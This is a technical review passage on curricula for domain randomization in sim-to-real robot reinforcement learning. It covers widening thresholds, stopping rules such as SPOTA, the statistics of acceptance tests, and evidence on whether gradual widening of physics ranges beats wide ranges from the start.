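ADR widens a range when the policy averages at least 20 targets at the edge of that range, whatever it scored before. This fixed threshold can't drift during training, but someone has to guess a sensible value. The ranges never grow if even the best possible policy averages 18, and they grow before the policy has learned much if a clumsy one already averages 20.

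HORIZON's comparison with the last checkpoint is a relative threshold, which can be set without knowing what return is achievable. A poor policy can pass it without improving, so HORIZON also needs its absolute test. A relative threshold also depends on two noisy measurements instead of one. Suppose, hypothetically, that each measured return has a standard error of 5% of its true value. The difference between two measurements then has a standard error of about 7%. With a tolerance of 5%, a policy that has lost nothing fails about 24% of the time, and one that has lost 10% passes about 24% of the time. Bai and colleagues base the comparison on a single rollout in the checkpoint's environment, so its reliability depends on how many robots that rollout covers.

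DORAEMON sets its threshold on the success rate. If success means reaching a certain return, a required rate of 50% means the median return must reach that level, and a required rate of 90% means the 10th percentile must reach it. The success rate does not show how far returns are above or below that level.

Using the mean instead of the median can change whether a policy passes a reward threshold. In simulation, OpenAI's smallest ADR policy for turning a block averaged 21.0 targets with a median of 15, so it would pass a threshold of 20 on the mean but not on the median. The other ADR policies and the manual one all had a median of 50, the maximum, although their means ranged from 34.4 to 46.7. Once the median reaches the maximum, it can't show further progress, so a curriculum based on it would treat these policies as equally ready for harder physics.

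People choose the number in each of these thresholds. The threshold for widening the range of perturbations doesn't have to be demanding, because it is only meant to keep training useful. DORAEMON's hopper did best with a required success rate of only 50%. The threshold for accepting a final policy has to be based on the robot's task, and a 50% success rate might be useless in a warehouse.

### How often luck widens a range

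Suppose the rule is to widen when at least 80% of a batch succeeds, and the policy's true success rate is 70%. With 20 episodes, the policy needs 16 successes, and the chance of getting them is

$$\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{20-k}=24\%.$$

With 100 episodes, the chance of reaching 80 successes is about 2%. A curriculum keeps testing, however, and moves on the first pass. Over ten independent batches of 20, the policy passes at least once with probability

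$$1-(1-0.24)^{10}\approx93\%.$$

If the same 200 episodes form two batches of 100, the chance falls to about 3%. Small batches make individual decisions noisier and also create more opportunities for a lucky result.

Raising the bar is a cheaper fix than using larger batches, but it delays policies that deserve to advance:

| Rule for widening | Widens by mistake (true rate 70%) | Widens correctly (true rate 85%) |
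|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 24% | 83% |
| 18 of 20 | 4% | 40% |
| 80 of 100 | 2% | 93% |

With an added lower threshold, the range widens at a success rate of 80% or above, narrows at 60% or below, and otherwise stays the same. If the true success rate is 70% and batches contain 20 episodes, the range widens 24% of the time, narrows 23% and stays the same 53%. Mistaken widening is as common as before because the upper threshold hasn't changed, but the lower threshold lets the range narrow again without doing so every time a batch falls just short of 80%. With batches of 100, widening and narrowing each happen about 2% of the time.

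A band works best when it is wide compared with the noise in a batch. Scores in ADR's block task lie between 0 and 50, so their standard deviation can't exceed 25, and the mean of 240 scores has a standard error of at most 1.6. ADR's band, from 10 to 20, is more than six times as wide as that.

A wide band preserves mistakes. If a lucky batch widens the range and the true success rate drops to 65%, a batch of 100 has only a 17% chance of falling to 60% or below, which would undo the change. This may not matter much during training, because the policy keeps improving and may soon perform well enough to justify the wider range. It matters more if someone later treats the final range as a measure of what the policy can do.

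### When training stops

The simplest stopping rule is to end training after a fixed number of steps. Ray trained every policy for a million steps, as did Satheesh and colleagues. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it doesn't show whether any policy is ready.

Another rule is to stop training when the range reaches its preset limit. By then the policy has met the threshold for widening at every stage, but it may still do badly in parts of the full range. An earlier policy from the same run may also be better. In the box-pushing experiment, policies got worse as the distribution approached its full width.

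A third rule is to stop training when the range no longer grows. DORAEMON's distribution stops growing when widening it further would push success below the required rate, and DR-SPCRL's budget can settle below its target. But growth can also pause by chance. If a policy has a 10% chance of passing each test, it fails ten in a row 35% of the time. Even a real obstacle can be temporary. In HORIZON, the policy failed at an actuation range that it later exceeded. Training should therefore stop only after a long enough plateau and some attempts to restart growth from easier settings.

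ADR has no stopping rule. Its published loop runs "until training is complete" but doesn't define completion. Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI found very long training helpful because ADR always supplies a challenging distribution. They rarely started from scratch, and most new experiments continued from the policy and ranges of earlier ones. To switch to a different network, they trained it to imitate the old network's action probabilities and value predictions, and it reached nearly the same performance without weeks or months of retraining. Because this kind of training has no natural end, the team has to decide when to take a policy out for testing.

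### SPOTA: could a new policy do much better?

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) proposes a more explicit stopping rule. Its method, SPOTA, extends Muratore et al. (2018). SPOTA uses domain randomization with a fixed distribution and stops when newly trained policies can't beat the current one by much.

A policy trained on a few randomly drawn simulators can exploit their peculiarities, so its score on them is too optimistic. Muratore and colleagues call this the *simulation optimization bias*. They approach it through the *optimality gap*, which is the difference in average return between the best possible policy and the candidate $\pi_c$:

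$$G(\pi_c)=\max_{\pi}J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)-J_{\text{avg}}(\pi_c).$$

Nobody knows the best possible policy, so they estimate the gap on a sample of $n$ simulators:

$$\hat G_n(\pi_c)=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\xi_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi_c,\xi_i).$$

This estimate is too high on average because the policy in the first term can specialize in the sampled simulators and the candidate can't. A stopping rule based on it is therefore cautious. In the paper's worked example, a catapult has to shoot as low as possible on an unknown planet, either Mars or Venus. With 30 random draws of the planet, the candidate's shot was 4.23 metres higher than the best achievable, while the estimated gap was 4.97 metres.

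One round of SPOTA goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set and train a *reference policy* on it, starting from the candidate's weights but with exploration reset. Do this 20 times, with new simulators each time.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the simulators that the reference trained on, with the same starting states and sensor noise for both. Record the reference's return minus the candidate's.
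4. If the difference is negative, look for another reference policy that does better on that simulator. If none beats the candidate, set the difference to zero.
5. Resample the recorded differences 1,000 times with replacement, and use the spread of the resampled means to compute an upper confidence bound on the gap.
6. If the bound is at most a chosen value $\beta$, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

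The resampling in step 5 is the statistical bootstrap. With $\bar G$ for the mean difference and $Q_{0.05}$ for the 5th percentile of the resampled means, the bound is

$$U=2\bar G-Q_{0.05}.$$

If $\bar G=42$ and $Q_{0.05}=36$, for instance, then $U=48$. With $\beta=50$, training would stop.

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. They set the threshold $\beta$ to 50 for the ball and 60 for the pole, and the final bounds were 46.42 and 55.14. The reward is at most 1 per step, so these thresholds are between 2% and 7% of the highest possible return, depending on whether one discounts later rewards.

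Each policy had 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole. Policies trained on a single nominal simulator failed every pole trial and all but two ball trials, though they had solved both tasks in simulation. The SPOTA policies transferred in most cases, and so did policies trained with EPOpt, which has no such stopping rule. The experiment is good evidence that randomization helps, but it doesn't show that stopping at this bound produces a better policy than stopping earlier or later.

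The rule also requires a lot of computation. Training starts with five simulators for the candidate and one for each of the 20 reference policies, so only a fifth of the training samples go to the candidate. Both simulator counts grow in the same proportion from round to round. After five rounds, the final candidate's last round of training accounts for about 7% of all training samples. Muratore and colleagues point out that the reference policies can train in parallel, which shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

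The bound concerns the candidate policy's average loss over the distribution of simulators, although the result is described as an approximate 95% guarantee that the policy loses no more than $\beta$ in a new simulator from that distribution. The policy could lose far more than $\beta$ in a particular simulator and very little in most others.

A small estimated gap doesn't show that the policy is good, because the candidate and the references may all be equally bad if the training algorithm is stuck. PAIRED's regret estimate fails in the same way when neither of its policies has learned a setting. Muratore and colleagues name the reliability of the training algorithm as their method's most important limitation. Anyone using the bound should therefore also require a minimum return.

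Adding simulators lowers SPOTA's estimate on average even for an unchanged candidate, because a reference policy has less chance to specialize. A falling bound therefore reflects both better policies and better measurement. In a curriculum, the bound would apply only to the distribution on which SPOTA computed it, so widening the perturbation range would require a new bound. It would be most practical to compute the bound after the range has stopped growing.

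### Stopping when several networks agree

In *Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies*, Sharma, Novoseller and colleagues (2022) looked for easier ways to tell when a policy trained in simulation is ready for the real robot. Their robot must smooth a crumpled square of cloth by repeatedly picking it up at one point and putting it down at another. The policy learns by imitating a hand-written controller, not by reinforcement learning, so the results apply to reward-driven curricula only by analogy.

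They tried two signals. One is the average reward over five simulated episodes. The other is disagreement among five networks trained on different random samples of the same demonstrations. If network $i$ proposes the value $a_{ij}(s)$ for component $j$ of an action with $M$ components, the disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{Var}_i\big(a_{ij}(s)\big)\right],$$

where the average is over situations from 200 demonstrations that the networks didn't train on. For each signal, one rule stops training when a smoothed curve passes a fixed threshold, and another stops when the curve has been nearly flat for long enough.

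| Stopping rule | Iteration (of 200) | Cloth coverage on the real robot ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement passes a threshold | 111 | **93.7 ± 0.4%** |
| Disagreement levels off | 117 | 87.2 ± 3.2% |
| Reward passes a threshold | 171 | 87.5 ± 5.1% |
| Reward levels off | 153 | 86.8 ± 3.7% |
| Full budget | 200 | 88.0 ± 4.8% |

Each row averages four real episodes, which began with the cloth covering about half of its full area. The disagreement rules used less than 60% of the training budget with no visible loss in performance. The first row looks best, but its lead over full-budget training is only a little more than one standard error, and Sharma and colleagues caution that such differences may come from noise in training. The study therefore supports stopping earlier to save time, but it is only weak evidence that longer training harms transfer.

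The saving also depends on earlier work, because Sharma and colleagues tuned the thresholds on data from simulated training that had already levelled off. The rules therefore help mainly with later runs of a similar task. Keeping five networks also takes extra computing resources, and their agreement doesn't guarantee that an action is right, since networks trained in the same faulty simulator can all choose the same wrong one. In a curriculum, the held-out situations would also have to include the harder settings. Otherwise the networks could agree in easy settings while the policy still failed in the hardest ones.

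### How many trials an acceptance test needs

An acceptance test starts with a stated distribution of conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) poses the problem of finding an interval that contains a policy's mean score over that distribution with high probability, given scores from independently drawn environments. The result applies only to that distribution. A *held-out test* also requires that its perturbations were not used to train or choose the policy.

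Held-out test ranges can overlap with what a policy saw in training. OpenAI tested its automatic domain randomization (ADR) policies on manually tuned ranges that had never served as ADR's training distribution, but the policies probably met many similar values of friction and mass as ADR's ranges grew. The test is therefore a fair check of whether training on one distribution works on another, but a weak check of how the policies handle unfamiliar physics.

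For pass-or-fail trials, the standard exact interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval. With $k$ successes in $n$ trials, its lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ solve

$$\mathbb{P}(X\ge k\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad \mathbb{P}(X\le k\mid p_U)=0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of successes. In an example from NVIDIA, a success rate of 90% in 70 trials, or 63 successes, gives a 95% interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, the interval shrinks to between 88.0% and 91.8%. A policy that must succeed at least 85% of the time therefore hasn't proved itself with 63 successes in 70.

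Many robot experiments are much smaller. *RoboLab* (2026), which introduces a simulated benchmark for manipulation, calculates that 10 episodes leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the true success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates Wilson intervals, a common type of approximate confidence interval, for every possible result of 10 trials. Ten successes in ten trials give an interval from 72% to 100%. OpenAI's best policy finished the Rubik's cube scramble in two of ten trials, which gives an interval from 6% to 51%.

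If no failure is tolerable during the test, the calculation is simpler. A policy with a failure rate $f$ gets through $n$ independent trials without failing with probability $(1-f)^n$. To have 95% confidence that $f$ is below 1%, one needs

$$0.99^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=299.$$

It takes 59 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. For the 1% target, a tester could instead decide in advance to allow one failure, which requires 473 trials.

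Changing the test plan partway through weakens the result. Suppose a tester plans to accept a policy if it completes 299 trials without failing, but after seeing one failure extends the test to 473 trials and accepts the policy if it doesn't fail again. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% then has a 7.6% chance of being accepted instead of 5%, because it can pass at either 299 or 473 trials.

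Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops one for testing whether a new policy succeeds more often than an old one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which can settle a comparison with fewer trials. The potential saving is large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that an ordinary test needs about 356 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. It also cites an audit of LIBERO, a popular robot benchmark, which found that many reported improvements weren't statistically significant.

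These formulas assume independent trials, and the survey warns that robot trials often share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. If trials come in sessions of $m$, and any two trials in a session have correlation $\rho$, the effective number is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 70 trials are run in seven sessions of ten, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 37 independent trials. Spreading the 70 trials over more days and set-ups would recover some of the lost information.

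### Letting the range grow around a frozen policy

An acceptance test checks a chosen range. To measure how wide a range a finished policy can tolerate, Akkaya and colleagues froze its weights and let automatic domain randomization (ADR) keep moving the limits. Since the policy can't learn, the ranges eventually stop growing. For their block policy trained with manual randomization, they stopped at an entropy of −0.348 nats per dimension, which corresponds to a typical width of 0.71.

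This method works for any policy, however it was trained, and sums up its tolerance in one number, but that number depends on ADR's thresholds. A limit stops moving outwards when the average falls below 20 of 50 targets, so the result measures how wide the range can get while the policy remains moderately competent at its edges.

Noise in the batch averages also tends to move the limit outwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen policy scores 30 at the nominal friction and loses half a point each time the limit moves out by 0.02. Without noise, the limit would stop at 0.42, where the average is 19.5. With a standard error of 1.5, a batch at that point still has more than a one-in-three chance of averaging at least 20, and each batch that does so moves the limit out again. The limit moves back only when a batch averages 10 or less. After a hundred batches, it would typically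 be at about 0.54, where the true average is 16.5. This is one reason to treat the frozen-policy entropy as an upper bound, as Akkaya and colleagues do.

A fair comparison would freeze each policy and test them all from the same starting ranges with the same thresholds. OpenAI's comparison doesn't fully meet this standard, because the entropy figures for the ADR policies come from the ranges they had reached in training.

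### Picking the winner inflates its score

Training produces many checkpoints, and the last isn't always the best. It is sensible to test them all and keep the one with the highest score, but that score will tend to be too high because picking the highest favors lucky results. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%. If each runs 20 test episodes, the highest score will average about 85%. With 100 episodes each, it will average about 77%.

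Running the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes this bias. But if those episodes come from the same ranges, the choice is still tailored to those ranges. A checkpoint that copes unusually well with low friction will be chosen if low friction is common in the test, but may do worse on a robot that mostly meets rough surfaces. Fresh episodes from the full simulated ranges would have given Tiboni and colleagues an unbiased success rate for their box-pushing policies, but they would not have been a held-out test.

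The cleanest arrangement uses one set of perturbations for training, a second for choosing the checkpoint and a third, used only once, for acceptance. If the team retrains a failed policy and tests it again on the third set, that set gradually becomes another way of choosing policies. Even if each attempt uses a fresh set of 299 trials and passing requires no failures, a policy that fails 1% of the time has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

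### What an average can hide

A single robot's friction and motor delay vary much less than the range used in training. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes across that range may fail 1% of the time on every robot, or it may fail every time on 1% of robots, which makes it useless to their owners. The average failure rate is the same in both cases.

Random testing is also poor at finding rare combinations. Suppose a policy always fails when two parameters are both in the top 5% of their ranges. That combination makes up 0.25% of the settings, and a test with 299 random draws has only a 53% chance of including it. If the failure needs three such extremes at once, the chance is about 4%. The policy could correctly pass a test for a failure rate below 1% and still fail every time these extremes occur together.

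One remedy is to test extreme combinations directly. Seven parameters have 128 combinations of lower and upper limits, or corners. To be 95% confident that the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time in every corner, one needs 59 trials without a failure in each, or about 7,550 episodes. The number per corner is the same as for a single setting, because a policy that succeeds less than 95% of the time in any corner has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials there. This is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot, and 17 parameters have over 131,000 corners. Testing corners can also miss the worst setting, which may lie inside the range, for instance at a delay that makes the robot oscillate.

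A search for failures, like Song and Schneider's genetic algorithm, concentrates on settings where the policy is likely to fail, looking for conditions in which it always does. Finding one failure proves that the policy has a weakness, but finding none doesn't provide a confidence bound, because the search didn't draw its settings at random from a stated distribution. Tests on randomly drawn settings complement the search by estimating how often the policy fails.

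### Checking the simulator against the robot

Running more simulated episodes cannot reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out. In their review of randomized simulations, Muratore and colleagues describe one check, the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient*, which is the ordinary correlation between policies' scores in simulation and on the robot. A value near 1 means that policies that score better in simulation also tend to score better on the robot. Unlike SPOTA's bound, the coefficient requires real trials of several policies.

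For the seven block-turning policies that OpenAI ran on its updated hand, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.69 between simulated and real scores. This is only a rough estimate, because it rests on seven policies with ten real trials each. The manual policy averaged 42.5 targets in simulation, third best of the seven, but 2.7 on the real hand, second worst. An acceptance test that used only the simulated score would have ranked it above the large ADR policy, which averaged 13.3 on the real hand.

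## Does gradual widening beat wide ranges from the start?

The case for a physics curriculum rests on two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that, with the same final range and training budget, a policy does better if it reaches that range gradually than if it starts there. The second is that a policy trained on a wider range works better on the real system. If narrow ranges transfer just as well, the wide range is unnecessary, even if a curriculum is a good way to reach it. If wide ranges help but order doesn't matter, one can randomize fully from the first episode.

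### The same ranges with and without a curriculum

OpenAI's results on the real hand don't distinguish between these claims, because the ADR policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. Akkaya and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of order. They trained four new policies from scratch, each on a fixed set of ranges that ADR had reached in its small, medium, large or XL block-turning policy. A fifth policy started in a single simulator and trained with ADR. All five trained for the same time, and the team repeatedly tested them in simulation on its old hand-tuned ranges.

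The ADR policy reached a high score much sooner than the fixed-range policies, which took longer to learn the wider their range was. The fixed-range policies had good ranges from the start, so finding such ranges can't be ADR's only benefit. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that a hard enough task with a wide enough range would be impossible to learn from scratch, but they didn't demonstrate this.

ADR learned faster, but if the fixed-range policies would eventually have caught up, the curriculum saves computing time without making the final policy more robust. The test may also have favoured ADR, because the hand-tuned ranges were much narrower than those ADR eventually reaches, and ADR trains on narrow ranges early on. Testing all five policies on the XL ranges would have been more direct. The comparison also used only one policy per setting and no real robot.

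Bai and colleagues compared HORIZON with a policy that trained on the hard ranges from the start, and evaluated each after it had stopped improving instead of after a fixed number of steps. The wide-from-the-start policy still couldn't stay upright reliably, so more training probably wouldn't have fixed this. But those ranges were deliberately beyond realistic conditions, and Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing policy learned with 95 parameters randomized from the first episode. Whether gradual widening is better therefore depends on how wide the ranges are and how much other help the policy gets.

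The vision networks that OpenAI trained for the same project provide an indirect test of why order matters. A vision network's training images are no less informative when its early performance is poor, so a curriculum that works mainly by keeping early episodes useful should help vision less than control. With about the same training time, ADR reduced the average error in the Rubik's cube's orientation on real images only from 7.8 to 7.5 degrees, but it raised the block-turning policy's mean score on the real hand about fivefold. This evidence is only suggestive because the final randomization ranges also differed in both comparisons. Vision clearly needed some randomization, since a network trained without any was off by 129 degrees on real images.

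### Pushing a two-legged robot

Tidd, Hudson and Cosgun (2020), in *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross five kinds of terrain, with a separate policy for each. First, the terrain became harder while outside forces held the robot up and guided its joints. Then those forces faded. Finally, the maximum random push on the body grew from 50 to 1,000 newtons in each direction. The difficulty increased whenever the robot reached the end of its practice terrain three times in a row.

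The comparison policies were trained with either weak pushes throughout or full-strength pushes from the start. The table gives the average share of the course that each policy covered in 500 trials on the hardest terrain, with pushes of up to 1,000 N.

| Pushes during training | Curved path | Gaps | Hurdles | Stairs | Stepping stones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 N throughout | 45.9% | 17.8% | 28.5% | 31.6% | 21.7% | 29.1% |
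| Up to 1,000 N throughout | 81.2% | 18.0% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 9.4% | 30.5% |
| Raised from 50 to 1,000 N | **87.1%** | **35.7%** | **28.6%** | **45.6%** | **24.5%** | **44.3%** |

Gradually increasing the strength of the pushes beat using full-strength pushes from the start on every terrain, by 6 to 23 percentage points. On hurdles, stairs and stepping stones, policies trained with full-strength pushes from the start did worse than policies trained with very weak pushes, even though the test used full-strength pushes. But the curriculum's advantage over training with very weak pushes was negligible on hurdles and small on stepping stones.

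The results don't show that the pushes had to grow gradually. Strong pushes from the start also made it harder to finish the practice terrain three times in a row, which could have delayed the first two stages. The robot may then have spent much of its training on easy terrain or with the guiding forces still on, though the test had neither. Tidd and colleagues saw a similar problem when they left out the terrain stage. On gaps, hurdles and stepping stones, the robot didn't succeed often enough to lose its guiding forces, and without them it covered less than 2% of the course. Waiting until the robot can walk and then switching straight to 1,000 N might work just as well as a gradual increase.

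In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain*, Tidd (2023) recommends raising difficulty only when the robot succeeds. The evidence is that reducing the guiding forces after successes gave 69.5% coverage on gaps and 79.0% on hurdles, while reducing them at a constant rate gave 15.2% and 22.8%. The constant rate did better on the curved path (97.7% against 89.8%) and equally well on stepping stones. Tidd and colleagues suspect that a rate tuned for each terrain would match the success-based rule everywhere.

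In the terrain stage, each increase in difficulty replaced the easier terrain, so the training range moved instead of widening. The finished gap policy covered 72% of the course at the final gap length, but only 15% with gaps two levels easier and 45% with the shortest gaps.

### A small test from 2026

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) compared gradual and immediate randomization on a motorized cart that swings a hanging pendulum upright. Every policy trained for three million steps. The curriculum widened the range of the randomized parameters linearly from zero to 10% on either side of their nominal values. The table shows how many of 100 simulated trials brought the pendulum near upright.

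| Training | Almost no noise | Moderate noise | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, gradual | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| All parameters, full range from the start | 100 | 100 | 0 (probably an error) |
| Four parameters, gradual | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Four parameters, full range from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No randomization, two runs | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 83 and 82 |

The zero in the second row is doubtful because Xu and Tran also list an average time of 2.88 seconds to reach the upright position in those trials, which is impossible if none reached it. The fourth row is a clearer failure, but the policy's average return of about −915 was better than the −1,329 of the successful policy in the row above. Under the reward formula, a pendulum that hung still for the full seven seconds would score about −7,000, so the failed episodes probably ended early, perhaps because the cart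 ran off its track. If so, the policy had learned to limit its penalty by ending episodes early, and training with another random seed might have avoided this.

With a curriculum, randomization raised the success rate under severe noise by only five or six points over no randomization, about one standard error. This experiment therefore provides some support for the claim about order but almost none for the claim about width.

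### A robot that didn't need randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) question whether policies need varied physics at all. They trained a four-legged Laikago robot to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics, and the policies walked on the real robot without further training. An earlier team had failed to transfer similar movements to the same model of robot in this way.

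Xie and colleagues tested the policies' limits by increasing one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for more than ten seconds. The simulation figures are averages over three policies per gait, while the real-robot figures come from only one.

| Limit | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra load | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
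| Lowest motor stiffness (normally 40 Nm/rad) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The robot's real delay was typically below 4 ms, and the manufacturer's figure for body mass is usually accurate to within 5%, so these policies had plenty of margin without being trained on wrong values. But the test only required the robot to stay balanced, so it could pass without following its commanded speed. The simulated limits were also too optimistic for pacing and climbing slopes.

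Xie and colleagues attribute the earlier team's failure to its design choices. That team used motor control more than five times as stiff and didn't give the policy an estimate of the body's velocity. They conclude that randomization is sometimes neither necessary nor sufficient. In their experiments, randomizing the parameters that caused trouble helped close the reality gap, but randomizing others produced conservative policies with little extra robustness.

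Xu and Tran's hardware tests also favour narrow ranges. The only swing-up policy that worked on the real cart had trained with three parameters varying by up to 5%. Policies trained on the 10% ranges failed, whether or not the ranges had widened gradually, and so did policies trained without randomization. The successful policy was trained with a curriculum, but Xu and Tran couldn't switch it off in that version of their program, so they don't know whether it mattered.

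Much more demanding movements can also transfer without an elaborate physics curriculum. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre-tall humanoid to run 100 metres on a real athletics track at an average of 7.14 m/s. They describe their randomization of friction, motors, body mass and centre of mass as standard, and the ranges were apparently fixed. Their curriculum applied to the commanded running speed.

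These successes show that some tasks don't need gradual widening, but they don't show that it would have been useless. Both teams made early training productive in other ways. Xie and colleagues simulated 1,600 robots in parallel and rewarded each one at every step for staying close to a rough sketch of the desired gait, so even a clumsy policy got useful feedback. Huang and colleagues rewarded resemblance to recorded movements and began a fifth of their episodes partway through a reference motion, so the policy could train on fast running before it could accelerate to that speed. Good calibration also helps, because a simulator close to reality doesn't need wide ranges to cover it. A physics curriculum is most likely to help when these aids are missing or when the robot must handle conditions far from nominal. For example, turning a Rubik's cube whose internal friction nobody has measured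 is much harder than walking under a known load on a known floor.

### One cautious behaviour or many

A policy with memory can work out which setting it is in and adjust, or it might settle on one cautious behaviour, such as gripping every cube hard enough for the heaviest. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesize that ADR leads to adaptation because a network with limited capacity can't memorize a separate solution for every simulator, so if the range is wide enough, it has to learn a general way of adapting. They call this *emergent meta-learning*. The network's weights don't change on the robot, so any adaptation has to happen in its memory.

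They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped a Rubik's cube up to 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. To find out whether memory was responsible, they interfered after the tenth and thirtieth flips:

- When they erased the policy's memory, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. The failure rate stayed near zero.
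- When they redrew the physics but left the memory alone, flips also slowed down and then recovered, and the policy failed more often than after losing its memory.
- When they disabled a random joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but the policy never did as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start.

Some of the initial speed-up doesn't come from learning the physics. The cube starts in a random position, which may be awkward, and Akkaya and colleagues note that its position has improved by the tenth flip. Erasing the policy's memory is a more informative test because the cube and the physics stay the same. However, the memory could hold more than knowledge of the physics. The policy receives positions but no velocities, so it has to infer motion from past observations and start again after an erasure. Inferring motion again should take only a fraction of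 a second, so it can't easily explain a recovery that lasts several flips.

The falling failure rates are weaker evidence because failed trials drop out. Suppose half of the trials have a 20% chance of failure at every flip and the other half never fail. The failure rate would be 10% on the first flip and about 2% on the eleventh, even though the policy had learned nothing. Akkaya and colleagues avoided this problem in the timing results by using only trials that reached 50 flips, but the failure rates include every trial.

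They also tested whether the network's memory held information about the physics by training a small second network to predict from it whether a parameter was above or below average. Accuracy for the cube's size rose from near chance to over 80% within seconds, while accuracy for its mass stayed between 50% and 60%. In the block task, accuracy for block size after 4.8 seconds was 68% for the small ADR policy, 75% for the medium, 79% for the large and 83% for the XL.

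The policy may not use everything that another network can read from its memory. The memory could reflect block size just because the fingers are further apart around a larger block. The rise from 68% to 83% could also reflect training time, since the policies with wider ranges had trained for longer. If each test used the policy's own training range, wider ranges would also have made large and small blocks easier to tell apart.

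Together, the tests are good evidence that the policy adapts to some extent. A better test of whether it uses a stored estimate of the physics would resample the simulator's physics and erase the policy's memory at the same time. If outdated estimates cause the extra failures, erasing the memory should reduce them. None of the tests included a policy trained on equally wide ranges from the start, so they show what wide ranges and memory can achieve together, but not that the ranges had to widen gradually.

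### Effects that no parameter represents

A curriculum varies only what the simulator contains. If $P_{\text{real}}$ is the real dynamics, $P_\xi$ the simulated dynamics with parameters $\xi$, and $D$ some measure of the difference between them, the closest match within a range $\Xi$ is

$$\delta(\Xi)=\min_{\xi\in\Xi}D(P_{\text{real}},P_\xi).$$

Widening the range can reduce $\delta$, but only down to a minimum set by the simulator's equations. Lowering that minimum requires changing the equations or adding a parameter.

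Xu and Tran's first swing-up policy worked in simulation, but on the real cart it changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped, and its plastic wheel broke within two seconds. Their equations include mass, damping and motor constants but don't model the wheel slipping or breaking, so a wider range for those parameters would not have taught the policy to protect the wheel. They fixed the problem by smoothing the policy's output with a filter, both in training and on the robot.

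The limit is less strict when one parameter can imitate a missing effect. Xie and colleagues used low motor stiffness to imitate friction in the motors. Akkaya and colleagues added models of delay and of play in the motors, and their random networks stood in for effects they hadn't thought to model. Their Rubik's cube policy could still turn the cube when they put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or prodded the cube with a plush giraffe. None of these disturbances had appeared in training, but the team didn't measure how much they reduced performance.

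### Who tuned the baselines

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the teams that invented them. ADR did best in OpenAI's experiments, DORAEMON beat ADR in experiments by Tiboni and colleagues, and GoFlow matched or beat both in experiments by Curtis and colleagues. Newer methods may be better, but a team also usually knows its own method best and spends more time tuning it. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary normally across settings, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A team that reports the best of ten settings for its own method and tries only one for the baseline will find an average lead of about 15 points.

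Giving both methods identical settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the settings may suit one better. Even OpenAI's closely matched comparison on the real hand tested ADR against outdated manual ranges rather than the best that manual tuning could achieve. HORIZON's baselines raise similar doubts.

Researchers who tested someone else's curriculum method have found smaller or less consistent benefits. In the 2025 laser study, DORAEMON only matched hand-tuned uniform ranges, and Xu and Tran got mixed results with a linear schedule. Both comparisons are useful checks on the inventors' claims, but neither involved a robot with many joints or the very wide ranges for which a curriculum should matter most.
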